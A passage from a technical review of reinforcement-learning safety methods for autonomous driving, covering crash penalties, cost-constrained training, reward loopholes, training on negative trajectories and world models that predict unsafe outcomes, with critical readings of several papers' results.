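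*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how to check a reward before training starts. The designer writes the reward as a small set of states and rules, and a program searches a model of the vehicle for cases that break a stated requirement. One requirement is that the reward never increases once an unsafe situation has occurred. This check could catch some of the faults in the audit, but only those that break a requirement the designer thought to write down.

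### Penalties that stop the car from driving

A realistic crash penalty could teach the car not to move. Suppose an untrained policy crashes every 2 km. With C = 100, it loses a net 98 points for every 2 km it drives, so training pushes it towards staying parked, where it gets no more practice.

Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives well, or raise the penalty in stages. In the example, C could start at 1, which is low enough to keep driving worthwhile, and rise to 400 once the policy drives 500 km between crashes. The penalty must reach its true value before training ends, or the finished policy will have learned only from penalties that were too low.

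They presented these replies as ideas for others to test. Post-training methods such as World Engine follow the first reply. CaRL trains from scratch, and Jaeger and colleagues keep its collision penalty small for the reason stated in the objection. The replies are plausible, but neither method is evidence that a policy can learn under a penalty close to the one that human crash rates imply.

### A limit on expected harm

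Instead of choosing a penalty, the designer can choose how much harm to allow. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the policy's expected reward, J_C(π) its expected cost, such as crashes per trip, and d the limit. The most common method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, replaces this with

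max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of ( J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ) ].

The multiplier λ acts as the price of a crash. Training first improves the policy with λ fixed and then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is one crash per 100 trips, the policy crashes on three, λ is 10 and η is 500. The new price is 10 + 500 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 20 points per crash. If the policy then improves to one crash in 200 trips, the price falls to 17.5. Training thus searches for the penalty that just keeps the policy within the limit.

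An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a cost limit differs from a fixed penalty. One policy earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, another earns 70 at a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first policy, which breaks the limit. A fixed penalty would select the second only if it exceeded 20 ÷ 7, or about 2.9 points per unit of cost, and the designer can't know that number in advance.

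But the limit applies to an average, so a policy that drives very safely on most roads could satisfy it while driving badly at one kind of junction. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is therefore unsuitable when every situation must be safe. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a variant in which λ depends on the state, so the penalty for risk can be higher when another vehicle cuts in than on an empty road.

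Crashes are also too rare for the penalty to adjust smoothly. A limit set at the human crash rate would allow about one crash in 83,000 trips of 10 km. A policy that met this limit would complete almost every batch of 1,000 trips without a crash, so the penalty would drift downwards and then jump after an occasional crash. Counting near misses as well as crashes would give a steadier estimate of risk.

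A limit of zero does not solve the problem, because the cost can never fall below zero and so λ can rise but never fall. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies groups of simulated agents, not cars, sets a maximum for λ. Once λ reaches that maximum, it acts as a fixed penalty chosen by hand.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) constrains a driving policy that an attacker tries to mislead by altering its sensor readings. A network trained with the attacker estimates the collision risk of the policy's actions, which must stay within a limit. The actions must also be similar with and without the interference. The success rate was at least 27.9% higher than with earlier methods, but that result is for the whole system, including a new kind of attacker, so it doesn't show how much the collision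 limit contributed.

### When normalisation hides a crash

A well-chosen penalty can still lose its effect inside the training algorithm. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, found this in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training that has become popular for driving. For each scene, the policy produces several paths, in this case four. GRPO scores them, subtracts the group's mean score μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

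A = (R − μ)/σ.

Suppose, to simplify, that each path gets one score. Three paths are perfect and the fourth crashes, so the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing each score's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives a training signal of +0.58 for each good path and −1.73 for the crash. In another scene, nobody crashes but the fourth path is slightly uncomfortable, and the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. The deviations and the standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, so the signals are again +0.58 and −1.73, and the policy receives the same correction for slight discomfort as for a crash.

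This matters because nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation after imitation training, and the scores within them differed mainly in matters such as comfort. Tang and colleagues had designed the reward so that a collision reduced it to zero, however well the path scored on comfort and progress, but dividing by σ removed this priority on safety.

Their correction is to divide by the same constant c in every scene:

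A = (R − μ)/c.

With the paper's value of c = 0.1, the crash gets a signal of −7.5 and the uncomfortable path gets −0.075. Neither version helps if all four paths crash, because every score then equals the mean.

#### Results of Plan-R1

Tang and colleagues trained a policy by imitation on a million samples from nuPlan and then post-trained it on 100,000 scenes. The policy received the positions of other road users directly, and a frozen copy of the imitation-trained network predicted how those road users would react. The table gives scores out of 100 from 15-second closed-loop tests, and higher is better in every column.

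| Training | Collision avoidance | Time to collision | Progress | Overall, replayed traffic | Overall, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.83 | 90.04 | 91.64 | 85.61 | 82.81 |
| With standard GRPO | 93.87 | 91.57 | 94.11 | 88.65 | 88.35 |
| With the fixed divisor | 97.32 | 95.02 | 91.94 | 91.23 | 90.04 |

Standard GRPO raised both overall scores, but collision avoidance fell by about one point. That decline could be chance, since the paper gives a single figure for each version, but there is no sign of the improvement the reward was meant to bring. The fixed divisor cut the shortfall in collision avoidance from 5.2 points to 2.7. The extra progress gained with standard GRPO was lost, but progress was no lower than before post-training, so the policy did not become safer just by slowing down.

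The share of groups with a violation also fell from 6.7% to 4.7%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the statement that nearly 80% of groups were free of violations at the start, so the two counts probably use different definitions or come from different stages of training.

The mechanism follows from the formula and should affect any driving reward that combines rare crashes with frequent small differences. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the training reward consists largely of the same measures as nuPlan's score, which gives all post-trained versions an advantage in this test. The comparison between the two divisors is fairer, since both versions trained on the same reward.

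### Reward loopholes

A loophole is behaviour that earns points without doing what the designer wanted. The standard example is a car that drives in circles to collect points for progress and never arrives. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a car can also earn rewards for speed or distance travelled while driving away from its destination. Measuring progress along the planned route removes that loophole.

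Standing still is the most common loophole in rewards that concentrate on safety. In Plan-R1, the reward for a path without violations is weighted 50% on time to collision, 20% each on comfort and speed limits, and 10% on progress. A car that stands still in a safe place therefore earns 90% of the maximum. When Tang and colleagues removed the progress term, the progress score fell from 91.9 to 69.0, while collision avoidance rose slightly, from 97.3 to 97.7. A developer who looked only at collisions would have chosen the reward that taught the car to make less progress. Replay training in World Engine similarly produced few crashes and little progress.

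Lu and colleagues' reward at Waymo penalised only closeness to other road users and the road edge, so it has the same weakness. Jaeger and colleagues point out that staying still would be optimal under this reward if other traffic reacted to the car. The policy drove because it also imitated human drivers, and because the replayed vehicles didn't react and would run into a car that stopped. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the rewards in use, a bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also earn.

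Roach's reward led some policies to stand still at green lights. It gives points for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so these policies collected more points by waiting through the green for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the number of samples per training update, the policy ended up not driving on many routes, and its driving score fell from 34 to 2. With CaRL's simpler reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

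CaRL makes only 100 points available on a route, so the car can't earn more by waiting. This caused a new problem in nuPlan, where the simulation runs for 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. Crashing after the finish didn't reduce the reward, so the policy learned to drive aggressively to make quick progress. Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every moment without a serious fault. Without CaRL's reward for progress, this bonus could encourage the car to wait.

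Rewards based on human ratings can also have loopholes. The rating-based score that Xu and colleagues use for the Waymo dataset checks a plan's position only after 3 and 5 seconds. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on this score could plan implausible motion between those points, or learn to match whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. The paper's training reward therefore checks the position every second and combines all the rated paths, giving more weight to those that people preferred. The paper still uses the original score for testing.

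Knox and colleagues suggest a simple way to confirm a suspected loophole. The designer takes a run that contains the odd behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove it, and adds up the points for both versions. If the original earns more, the reward is at fault, and further training is likely to strengthen the behaviour.

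## Training the policy to reject unsafe actions

An imitation loss measures only distance from the recorded path, so a path half a metre away gets the same penalty whether or not it hits a cyclist. Similarly, if the human driver brakes behind a stopped car, the loss is the same for a plan that ends four metres too far forward and crashes as for one that ends four metres short and only leaves a bigger gap. Escape trajectories have the same weakness as training examples, because they also show only what to do and not what to avoid.

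Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found that staying close to the human path does little to protect a car. They ran a policy called VaVAM in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings. Its plans lay a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in runs that it completed. Part of this difference may arise because a car that crashes early has less time to drift from the recorded route, but the plans that led to crashes were clearly not the ones farthest from the human path.

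Imitation learning does not give the policy several paths through the same scene to compare, with the unsafe ones labeled. Researchers call a path that is labeled unsafe and used in training a negative trajectory, or a negative. Training on negatives has improved benchmark scores modestly. Much of the improvement has come from keeping the car on the road, and less from avoiding other vehicles.

### The preference loss

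Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, trained a policy that gives a probability to each of 8,192 fixed paths and drives the most probable one. For each scene, a program picks a chosen path w and a rejected path l. Training then reduces the loss that AlignADV applied to its scenario generator:

−log σ( β [ log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l) ] ),

where π is now the policy's probability for a path, π₀ is its probability before this stage, and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen path and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626.

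The loss also falls to 0.626 if the chosen path's probability halves and the rejected path's drops to an eighth. The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it can fall while the chosen path becomes less likely and the lost probability moves to other paths that nobody has labelled for that scene. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) guards against this by adding the term −log π(w), which grows when the expert's action becomes less likely. It also ranks two or three rejected actions by risk, so the policy learns that some mistakes are worse than others. DriveDPO keeps its earlier training loss alongside the new one and penalises drift from the earlier policy.

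Training does not require pairs of paths. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) labels single paths as desirable or undesirable and compares each with an average. According to the paper, an average over all candidates would be biased because many of them are infeasible or unsafe, so it uses a separate reference set instead.

### Which path to reject

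Before any preference training, DriveDPO learns from a target that already combines safety with human likeness. A program simulates all 8,192 paths in every training scene and gives each a NAVSIM score. Collisions and road departures multiply that score, so either can bring it down to zero, while progress, time to collision and comfort are averaged. The target probability of a path is proportional to

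score × e^(−0.1d),

where d is its distance from the human path. At equal distance, a path that scores 0.9 gets three times the probability of one that scores 0.3, and a path that scores zero gets none.

The preference stage then draws 1,024 paths from the policy's own distribution. The chosen path is always the one with the highest target value. Rejecting the path with the lowest value may be ineffective, because it may be an absurd path that the policy hardly ever picks, such as a sharp turn off an open road. Cutting such a path's probability from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the loss without changing how the car drives.

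Shang and colleagues therefore rejected a path that the policy might plausibly take. Among paths that score below 0.3, one version rejects the path nearest to the human's, and the other rejects the path nearest to the chosen one. The table gives results on about 12,000 ordinary NAVSIM scenes, and higher numbers are better.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
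|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Simulator score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then rejecting the lowest-ranked path | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| Both, then rejecting the unsafe path nearest the chosen one | 98.1 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| Both, then rejecting the unsafe path nearest the human one | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

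Most of the improvement came before the preference stage. Adding the simulator's score to the human paths raised the overall result by 6.3 points, and the best preference training added another 1.2. Human paths still mattered, since the policy that learned from the score alone had the most collisions. Shang and colleagues attribute those collisions to aggressive driving.

Using a human-looking path as the rejected example raised the score by 0.7 points over rejecting the lowest-ranked path, and using one near the chosen path raised it by 0.4. The paper's text gives these gains as 1.2 and 0.9, but its table shows that those are gains over having no preference stage. Rejecting the lowest-ranked path was enough to achieve nearly all the reduction in collisions, and the closer rejected paths mainly helped keep the car on the road.

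Shang and colleagues used NAVSIM's score both to label the training paths and to grade the test, so some of the gain reflects a better fit to that score. Closed-loop testing would be a stronger check. On Bench2Drive, the finished policy completed 30.6% of the 220 routes without a fault, while the older planner TCP completed 30.0%, a difference of one or two routes. The team did not run the version without preference training on Bench2Drive, so the test doesn't measure what the rejected paths contributed.

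### NegWAM and failures within a metre

*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies negatives to a world-action model, a network that generates a video of the next few seconds together with the car's path. Its method, NegWAM, can't take negatives from the policy's own output as DriveDPO does, because eight paths drawn for the same scene differed by only two centimetres on average.

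NegWAM instead searches a fixed list of about 16,000 paths:

1. For every training scene, a program keeps the paths whose average distance from the expert path is less than 1.0 metre.
2. The NAVSIM evaluator simulates each of them among the recorded traffic. A path counts as a failure if its score is zero, for example because it hits something, leaves the road, drives against the traffic or runs a red light.
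3. Training discards failures closer than 0.3 metres to the expert path and picks up to 16 of the rest at random each time it uses the scene.

About 86% of training samples had at least one such failure, at a median distance of 0.80 metres from the expert path. So in most scenes, a plan can get a nearly perfect imitation score and still fail.

#### The repulsion loss

Each negative pushes the policy's planned path away if the two come too close. If a is the distance from the negative to the expert path and d the distance from the negative to the plan, the loss is

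max(0, 0.9a − d).

If a negative example lies 0.80 metres from the expert path, the margin is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 metres. A plan 0.50 metres from the negative example receives a penalty of 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22. The expert path receives no penalty because it is 0.80 metres from the negative example, which is outside the margin.

The margin has to depend on a. With a fixed margin of 0.72 metres, a negative only 0.40 metres from the expert path would penalise the expert path by 0.32, and the policy would learn to avoid the correct path. The scaled margin is 0.36 metres, which is less than the 0.40-metre distance, so this negative adds no penalty to the expert path.

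The model builds a path by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Its estimate of the final path is unreliable while much noise remains, so the repulsion loss has less weight at those steps. The model learns to imitate the expert throughout.

#### The compatibility task

Repulsion only compares shapes. To make the network relate a path to what the camera shows, Zhang and colleagues also feed it the expert path and the negatives as extra inputs. The network gives each path a score s, and training reduces

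−log [ exp(s⁺/0.1) / ( exp(s⁺/0.1) + Σ exp(sₖ⁻/0.1) ) ],

where s⁺ is the expert path's score and the sₖ⁻ are the scores of the negatives. The loss is small when the expert path scores well above all of them. The part of the network that plans can't see these extra inputs, so it can't copy the answer from them, but it shares its weights with the part that scores them. After training, the developers remove the scoring part, and planning takes almost exactly as long as before.

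As an illustration, Zhang and colleagues paired three paths with three scenes from different cities. Each path scored highest in its own scene and below zero in the other two. This shows that the scores depend at least partly on whether the path matches the scene, but telling a Boston path from a Pittsburgh one is much easier than telling a safe path from an unsafe one 80 centimetres away.

#### How large is the gain?

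NegWAM scored 93.3 on the ordinary scenes of navtest and 40.4 on navhard, the set of difficult NAVSIM scenes that SimScale also used. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt BeyondDrive, an earlier method based on near-expert failures, on their own model, and it scored 38.8 on navhard. The paper's headline gain of 4.1% is the 1.6-point difference as a percentage of BeyondDrive's score.

The same model trained for equally long without negatives is a more informative comparison. It scored 38.2, so the negatives added 2.2 points. Repulsion alone added 0.9 and the compatibility task alone 0.6. However, navhard has no separate validation set, and the researchers chose the reported settings as the best of seven they tried on the test scenes. The other six scored between 39.0 and 39.8, so a gain of one or two points is a fairer estimate.

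The breakdown by failure type matters more for safety. In this table, DriveWAM is the model before training with negatives. HD-Score, HUGSIM's overall measure, combines route completion with collisions, road departures, time to collision and comfort.

| Test | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|
| navhard, recorded scenes: no at-fault collision | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| navhard, recorded scenes: stays on road | 88.7 | 94.4 |
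| navhard, simulated follow-ups: no at-fault collision | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| navhard, simulated follow-ups: stays on road | 75.8 | 78.0 |
| navtest, overall | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| HUGSIM, easy: HD-Score | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| HUGSIM, medium: HD-Score | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| HUGSIM, hard: HD-Score | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| HUGSIM, extreme: HD-Score | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| HUGSIM, all: HD-Score | 27.2 | 30.6 |

NegWAM learned to stay on the road but not to avoid collisions. DriveDPO's closest negatives had a similar effect. A likely reason is that nearly every scene has a road edge, but far fewer have another vehicle within a metre of the expert path. Most failures near the expert path are therefore probably road departures. To reduce collisions, a developer could draw a fixed share of the negatives from paths that hit something.

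The researchers ran the same network in HUGSIM without further training. Its overall score rose by 3.4 points, or 12.5%, but the whole gain came from the easy scenes. Its scores fell at the other three difficulty levels, including the two hardest, where aggressive drivers may steer at the ego vehicle. The results are therefore evidence of better routine driving in a new simulator but, if anything, evidence against better responses to danger.

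HUGSIM scores also depend on factors that have little to do with rejecting hazards. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues raised VaVAM's score from 18.1 to 31.0 without further training by smoothing its plans so that the controller could follow them. A developer should rule out such faults before concluding that a policy needs negative examples.

### Learning from takeovers

A driver's takeover directly supplies a pair of actions, the one the policy proposed and the one the driver preferred. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on such pairs, but the driver was a program with complete information about the CARLA simulation. The program took control for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its own steering differed sharply from the policy's.

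Each round of training has two steps. The policy first imitates the program's driving during the takeovers, mixed with its original data. It then learns to prefer the program's action w to its own most probable action l, with the loss

−log σ( β log π(w) − β log π(l) − γ ) + log σ(−γ),

where β and γ are both 0.1. Once the program's action has become the policy's own first choice, w and l are the same and the loss is exactly zero, so training stops pushing. The next round collects new takeovers from the improved policy. The negatives are never too easy, because each is what the policy was about to do.

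The results are for the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for faults.

| Training after imitation | Driving score | Routes completed without a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| One round, imitating takeovers only | 63.6 | 29.8 |
| One round, preferences only | 63.4 | 33.2 |
| One round, both | 65.9 | 34.9 |
| Four rounds, both | 71.4 | 40.8 |

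Adding the preference step to imitation raised the share of faultless routes by 5 percentage points, or about 11 routes. This is the best closed-loop evidence that training a policy to reject bad actions helps beyond training it to copy good ones. However, the preference step also involved more training on the takeovers, with ten passes compared with one, so the gain may not be due entirely to the form of the loss. Repeated rounds helped at least as much, but the fifth brought no further gain.

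The policy's success rate in emergency-braking scenarios rose from 36.7% to 56.7%. Its speed relative to other traffic hardly changed, so it did not become safer by slowing down. Its score also rose from 68.2 to 76.7 on a separate set of scenes with hidden hazards, which it had not trained on. Its average distance from recorded paths grew slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so an open-loop test would not have shown the improvement.

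*Learning from Mistakes* criticises TakeAD and similar methods for learning only from the moments after a takeover, which leaves small safety margins. A policy trained this way may learn to escape close encounters but not to avoid them. Human corrections on the road have the same problem, which Ren and colleagues reduced by moving the corrections earlier.

Real people can also supply the preferences. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), a person watches a simulated car and corrects it with a gamepad. The method also applies each correction to the states it predicts would have followed. One full session took under 12 minutes and about 1,800 steps of human control. The simulator, MetaDrive, is far simpler than real traffic, so these figures are weak evidence of how much human time a road policy would need.

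### Learning a cost from whole drives

A developer may know that a drive was bad but not which moment made it bad. A fleet may have some drives that ended in complaints or crashes, and many more that nobody has sorted. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) trained a network to identify risky actions from such data.

The method draws a group of K drives from the bad folder and another K from the unsorted collection. The network predicts a cost for every action, and a group's score S is the average total cost of its drives. Training reduces

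−log [ exp(S_bad) / ( exp(S_bad) + exp(S_unsorted) ) ],

so the network learns to give higher costs to whatever is more common in the bad drives.

Groups work better than single drives because the unsorted collection also contains bad drives. If 20% of its drives are good, a randomly drawn group of eight has a 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% chance of containing at least one good drive, and a group of 32 has a 99.9% chance.

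The policy then imitates the unsorted drives, weighting each by e^(−C/β), where C is the drive's predicted cost. With β = 2, a drive with a cost of 2 counts about seven times as much as one with a cost of 6.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses a second network to estimate the total cost that will follow each action, and adds this estimate to the policy's imitation loss. The policy can therefore learn to avoid an action that is harmless at first but leads to trouble later, such as following too closely.

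In these papers, both methods were tested with 50 bad drives on six simulated robot tasks, such as walking quickly under a speed limit or steering a point around hazards, but not on cars. SafeMIL was safer than the alternatives in four tasks and competitive in the other two. OSIL's average penalty for unsafe behavior was nearly 2.8 times lower than that of the best method it was compared with, but the comparison did not include SafeMIL.

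OSIL's additional tests suggest limits to such methods in traffic. Safety declined as the number of bad examples fell from 50 to 5, because the set contained fewer kinds of bad behaviour. OSIL still outperformed the other methods when a fifth of the bad examples were mislabelled, but it became less safe as the share rose to half. In another test, the bad examples also failed at the task, and none of the methods produced a safe policy. There are far more ways to go wrong in traffic than in these tasks. Labelling whole drives can also lead the network to learn misleading cues. If most of the bad drives happened in rain, for example, it could learn to treat rain itself as unsafe.

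### Wrong labels and new hazards

All these methods need a way to decide which paths are unsafe. DriveDPO and NegWAM test paths among recorded vehicles that don't react, so a safe merge may count as a collision and the policy may learn to refuse gaps that people use every day. NegWAM would also miss the danger in a plan whose four seconds end with the car at speed just short of a queue, because the car has not hit anything yet. It also gives the same label to putting a wheel over the road edge and hitting a pedestrian.

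*DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh et al., 2026) uses an explicit geometric rule to judge plans. A program simulates how the car would follow a plan, places the car's four corners and centre on maps of the road and of other vehicles, and counts the positions that break a limit. Among the policy's own samples, it chooses the safe path with the most clearance and rejects the unsafe path nearest to the expert's.

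Anyone can inspect such a rule, which is an advantage over a learned judge, but it covers only what its maps contain. As described, it would not penalize a path through a pedestrian, and an object narrower than half the car could fit between the five points. It also doesn't account for progress or comfort, so the path with the most clearance may be needlessly cautious. The same rule can check plans while the car drives, which raises separate problems.

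TakeAD can also mislabel actions because, during a takeover, it counts the policy's action as worse than the program's whenever the two differ, even if both would have been safe.

Even with correct labels, training can push the policy away from one hazard and into another. Suppose the negative in the worked example lies 0.80 metres to the left of the expert path, where a cyclist is riding, and a van is parked on the right. A plan 0.40 metres to the right of the expert path is 1.20 metres from the negative, so the repulsion loss is zero even if the plan clips the van. Only imitation, or a second negative on the right, moves the plan back toward the expert path.

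Zhang and colleagues show two cases in which NegWAM crashed and the original model did not. In one, the expert passed a stopped car on the left, the original model slowed down behind it, and NegWAM drove straight into it. They did not test whether the repulsion caused this, but the example shows that a policy can lose a safe response while its average score improves.

DriveDPO and TakeAD draw new negatives from the current policy, so each new mistake can become the next rejected path. NegWAM takes its failures from a fixed pool, so a mistake outside that pool gets no correction. For a planner that chooses from a fixed list of paths, a developer can also check for the problem by adding up the probability of all the unsafe paths in each scene before and after training. If the total has not fallen, the training has only moved the policy from one unsafe path to another.

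## Predicting unsafe outcomes and rejecting actions while driving

A driving program can also avoid unsafe actions by considering several before acting, predicting the outcome of each and discarding those that end badly. In the cut-in described at the start, the car could carry on, brake, or swerve into an occupied lane. The program predicts a collision if the car carries on and a side impact if it swerves, so the car brakes.

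The same loop works in training, where the predictions supply the rewards and the policy learns from predicted crashes rather than real ones. Unlike a set of negative trajectories, a predictor can score paths that nobody has labelled. But the predictor must then learn what is dangerous in place of the policy, and its training data usually contain just as few dangerous situations.

### World models trained only on safe driving

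The predictor is often a world model, a learned network that predicts how the scene will develop if the ego vehicle takes a given action. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *AD-R1* that such models tend to predict a safe future even for an unsafe plan. For example, a model may predict that a pedestrian in the vehicle's path will vanish, or that a lawn in its path will turn into asphalt. They call this optimistic bias and attribute it to the lack of failures in the training data.

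In recordings of good driving, the space the car moves into is always free by the time it arrives. A network can therefore learn to treat any planned path as clear just because it is planned. This error resembles that of the policy that predicts braking from its own brake light, and tests on ordinary recordings would miss it for the same reason.

A policy trained with such a predictor is rewarded for driving at a pedestrian. When Yan and colleagues used a standard world model to post-train the planner DiffusionDrive, its NAVSIM score fell from 88.1 to 85.3.

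### AD-R1: adding failures to recorded scenes

AD-R1's world model divides the space around the car into cubes with 40-centimetre sides and predicts what will occupy each cube over the next three seconds. To show it some failures, a program edits recorded scenes from nuScenes. It picks a target, which can be a point just off the road, a solid object such as a wall, or the place where another road user will soon be. It then bends the ego vehicle's path towards the target:

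position at step k = (1 − γₖ) × (position if the car carries on) + γₖ × (position on a straight course to the target),

with γₖ = (k/K)². Over six half-second steps, the target's share of the mix is 3% after half a second, 25% after 1.5 seconds and 100% after three, so the car drifts into the obstacle without a sudden jerk.

The program then shifts the recorded surroundings to match the new path. The other road users continue as they did in the recording, so in a collision the ego vehicle overlaps with them. The world model can learn from this that contact occurs, but not how a collision moves the vehicles or how another driver might have swerved.

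The researchers made 1,800 such clips, of which 40% show collisions with other road users, 30% show collisions with fixed objects, and 30% show the car leaving the road. A fifth of the training samples came from these clips. The researchers also changed the network to give more weight to whatever lies along the planned path, and added a penalty when the car in the prediction strays from that path. Without the penalty, the model could avoid predicting a crash by predicting that the car swerves.

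#### The risk benchmark

Yan and colleagues tested world models on 450 separate clips with unsafe paths. Each score is the volume occupied in both the prediction and the correct answer, as a percentage of the volume occupied in either.

| World model | Whole scene | Close to the ego vehicle's path | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 21.0 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| I²-World | 30.9 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
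| AD-R1 | 40.2 | 45.9 | 25.1 |

AD-R1's model scored more than twice as high as I²-World close to the path, where an obstacle vanishing from the prediction matters most. The score also falls when a model predicts an obstacle in slightly the wrong place, so 45.9 doesn't mean that AD-R1's model missed half the obstacles. For example, placing a 1.8-metre-wide car 0.6 metres too far to one side reduces the overlap score to 50%.

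The test clips appear to have been made with the same editing procedure as the training clips, and the other two models weren't trained on those clips. Every path in the benchmark is unsafe, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model predicts a crash for a safe plan.

#### The planning gain

During post-training, DiffusionDrive proposed 64 paths per scene, and the world model predicted the outcome of each. A reward computed from these predictions penalised collisions and leaving the road. The planner's NAVSIM score rose from 88.1 to 89.8. Most of the improvement over the optimistic world model came from the synthetic failures, which alone raised the score from 85.3 to 89.1.

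The collision rate fell only slightly, from 1.8% to 1.6%, a difference of about 24 of the 12,000 test scenes, and the time-to-collision score stayed the same. The planner mainly got better at staying on the road (from 96.2 to 97.5) and making progress (from 82.2 to 84.8). NegWAM showed the same pattern. AD-R1's use of standard GRPO may be one reason collisions changed so little, since Tang and colleagues found a weakness in how standard GRPO handles rare crashes.

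A second planner, ReCogDrive, improved its score from 86.5 to 91.9. Its own reinforcement learning had already raised the score to 90.8, so the paper reports only the remaining 1.1 points as a gain.

Adding more synthetic failures did not always help. When failures made up half of the world model's training samples, the model predicted obstacles near the path about as well as before, but the planner scored 87.4, lower than without post-training. Yan and colleagues note that the simplified physics of the synthetic clips made the model worse at predicting scenes in general.

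### ReSim: unsafe driving from a simulator

In *ReSim* (2025), Yang, Chitta and colleagues took the unsafe examples from the CARLA simulator, where a car can crash without hurting anyone. Their world model predicts four seconds of front-camera video for a given path. They trained it on about four million clips of real driving from the web, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. In some of the CARLA clips a competent program drove the car, and in the others a program chose steering and speed at random. The model learns what streets look like from the real clips, and it learns from the random driving what happens when a car leaves the road or hits something.

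A second network, Video2Reward, scores the predicted video. It learned to do this from CARLA's record of collisions and other faults. Because it builds on a general-purpose vision network, it also works on realistic video.

The researchers tested the combination on 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners fails and the other succeeds. For each scene, ReSim predicted the result of both plans, and the car followed the plan with the better score.

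| How the plan was chosen | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always the first planner | 47.7 |
| Always the second planner | 47.2 |
| Vista, an earlier world model | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| ReSim trained without simulated driving | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

These figures also show how often each method chose the better plan. The better plan scores 94.2 on average and the worse one 0.7, so ReSim's score of 74.1 means it picked the better plan in roughly 79% of scenes. The rate is about 74% without simulated driving and about 63% for Vista, while random choice would give 50%. ReSim is clearly useful for choosing between plans, but it still picked the failing one in about one scene in five.

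The comparison removed all the CARLA clips, including those with a competent driver, so the unsafe clips may not explain the whole difference. Training on simulated driving also made the model better at following ordinary paths. On Waymo recordings it had not trained on, the error between the requested path and the path in the video fell from 1.18 to 0.86, compared with 1.89 for Vista.

ReSim is too slow to check plans while the car is driving because it generates each video in many small steps. Yang, Chitta and colleagues ran a simple planner inside its predicted video, but they left training a policy there for future work.

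### RaWMPC: trying hazardous actions on purpose

Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use the predictor while the car drives. Their system, RaWMPC, proposes ten sequences of steering, throttle and braking, each ten steps long. The world model predicts the car's position and the probability of events such as a collision, and each sequence gets a cost

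C = Σₖ ηₖ ( −Dₖ + Σⱼ λⱼ Eₖⱼ ),

where Dₖ is the progress made at step k in metres and Eₖⱼ the probability of event j. The severity λ is 30 for a collision, 15 for ignoring a traffic sign and 10 for leaving the lane. The weight η halves with each step until it reaches one-eighth, because later predictions are less certain.

Suppose that carrying on gains 2 metres in the first step with a 20% chance of a collision, while braking gains 1 metre with a 1% chance. Carrying on totals −2 + 30 × 0.2 = 4, and braking totals −1 + 30 × 0.01 = −0.7. The car takes the sequence with the lowest total, so here it brakes.

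#### How the world model meets the danger

The world model learns from what happens when the car drives in a simulator. At first the car drives at random. Later, a program ranks 50 possible action sequences by predicted cost and usually carries out one of the five best. But in a growing share of cases, up to 30%, it deliberately carries out one of the five worst.

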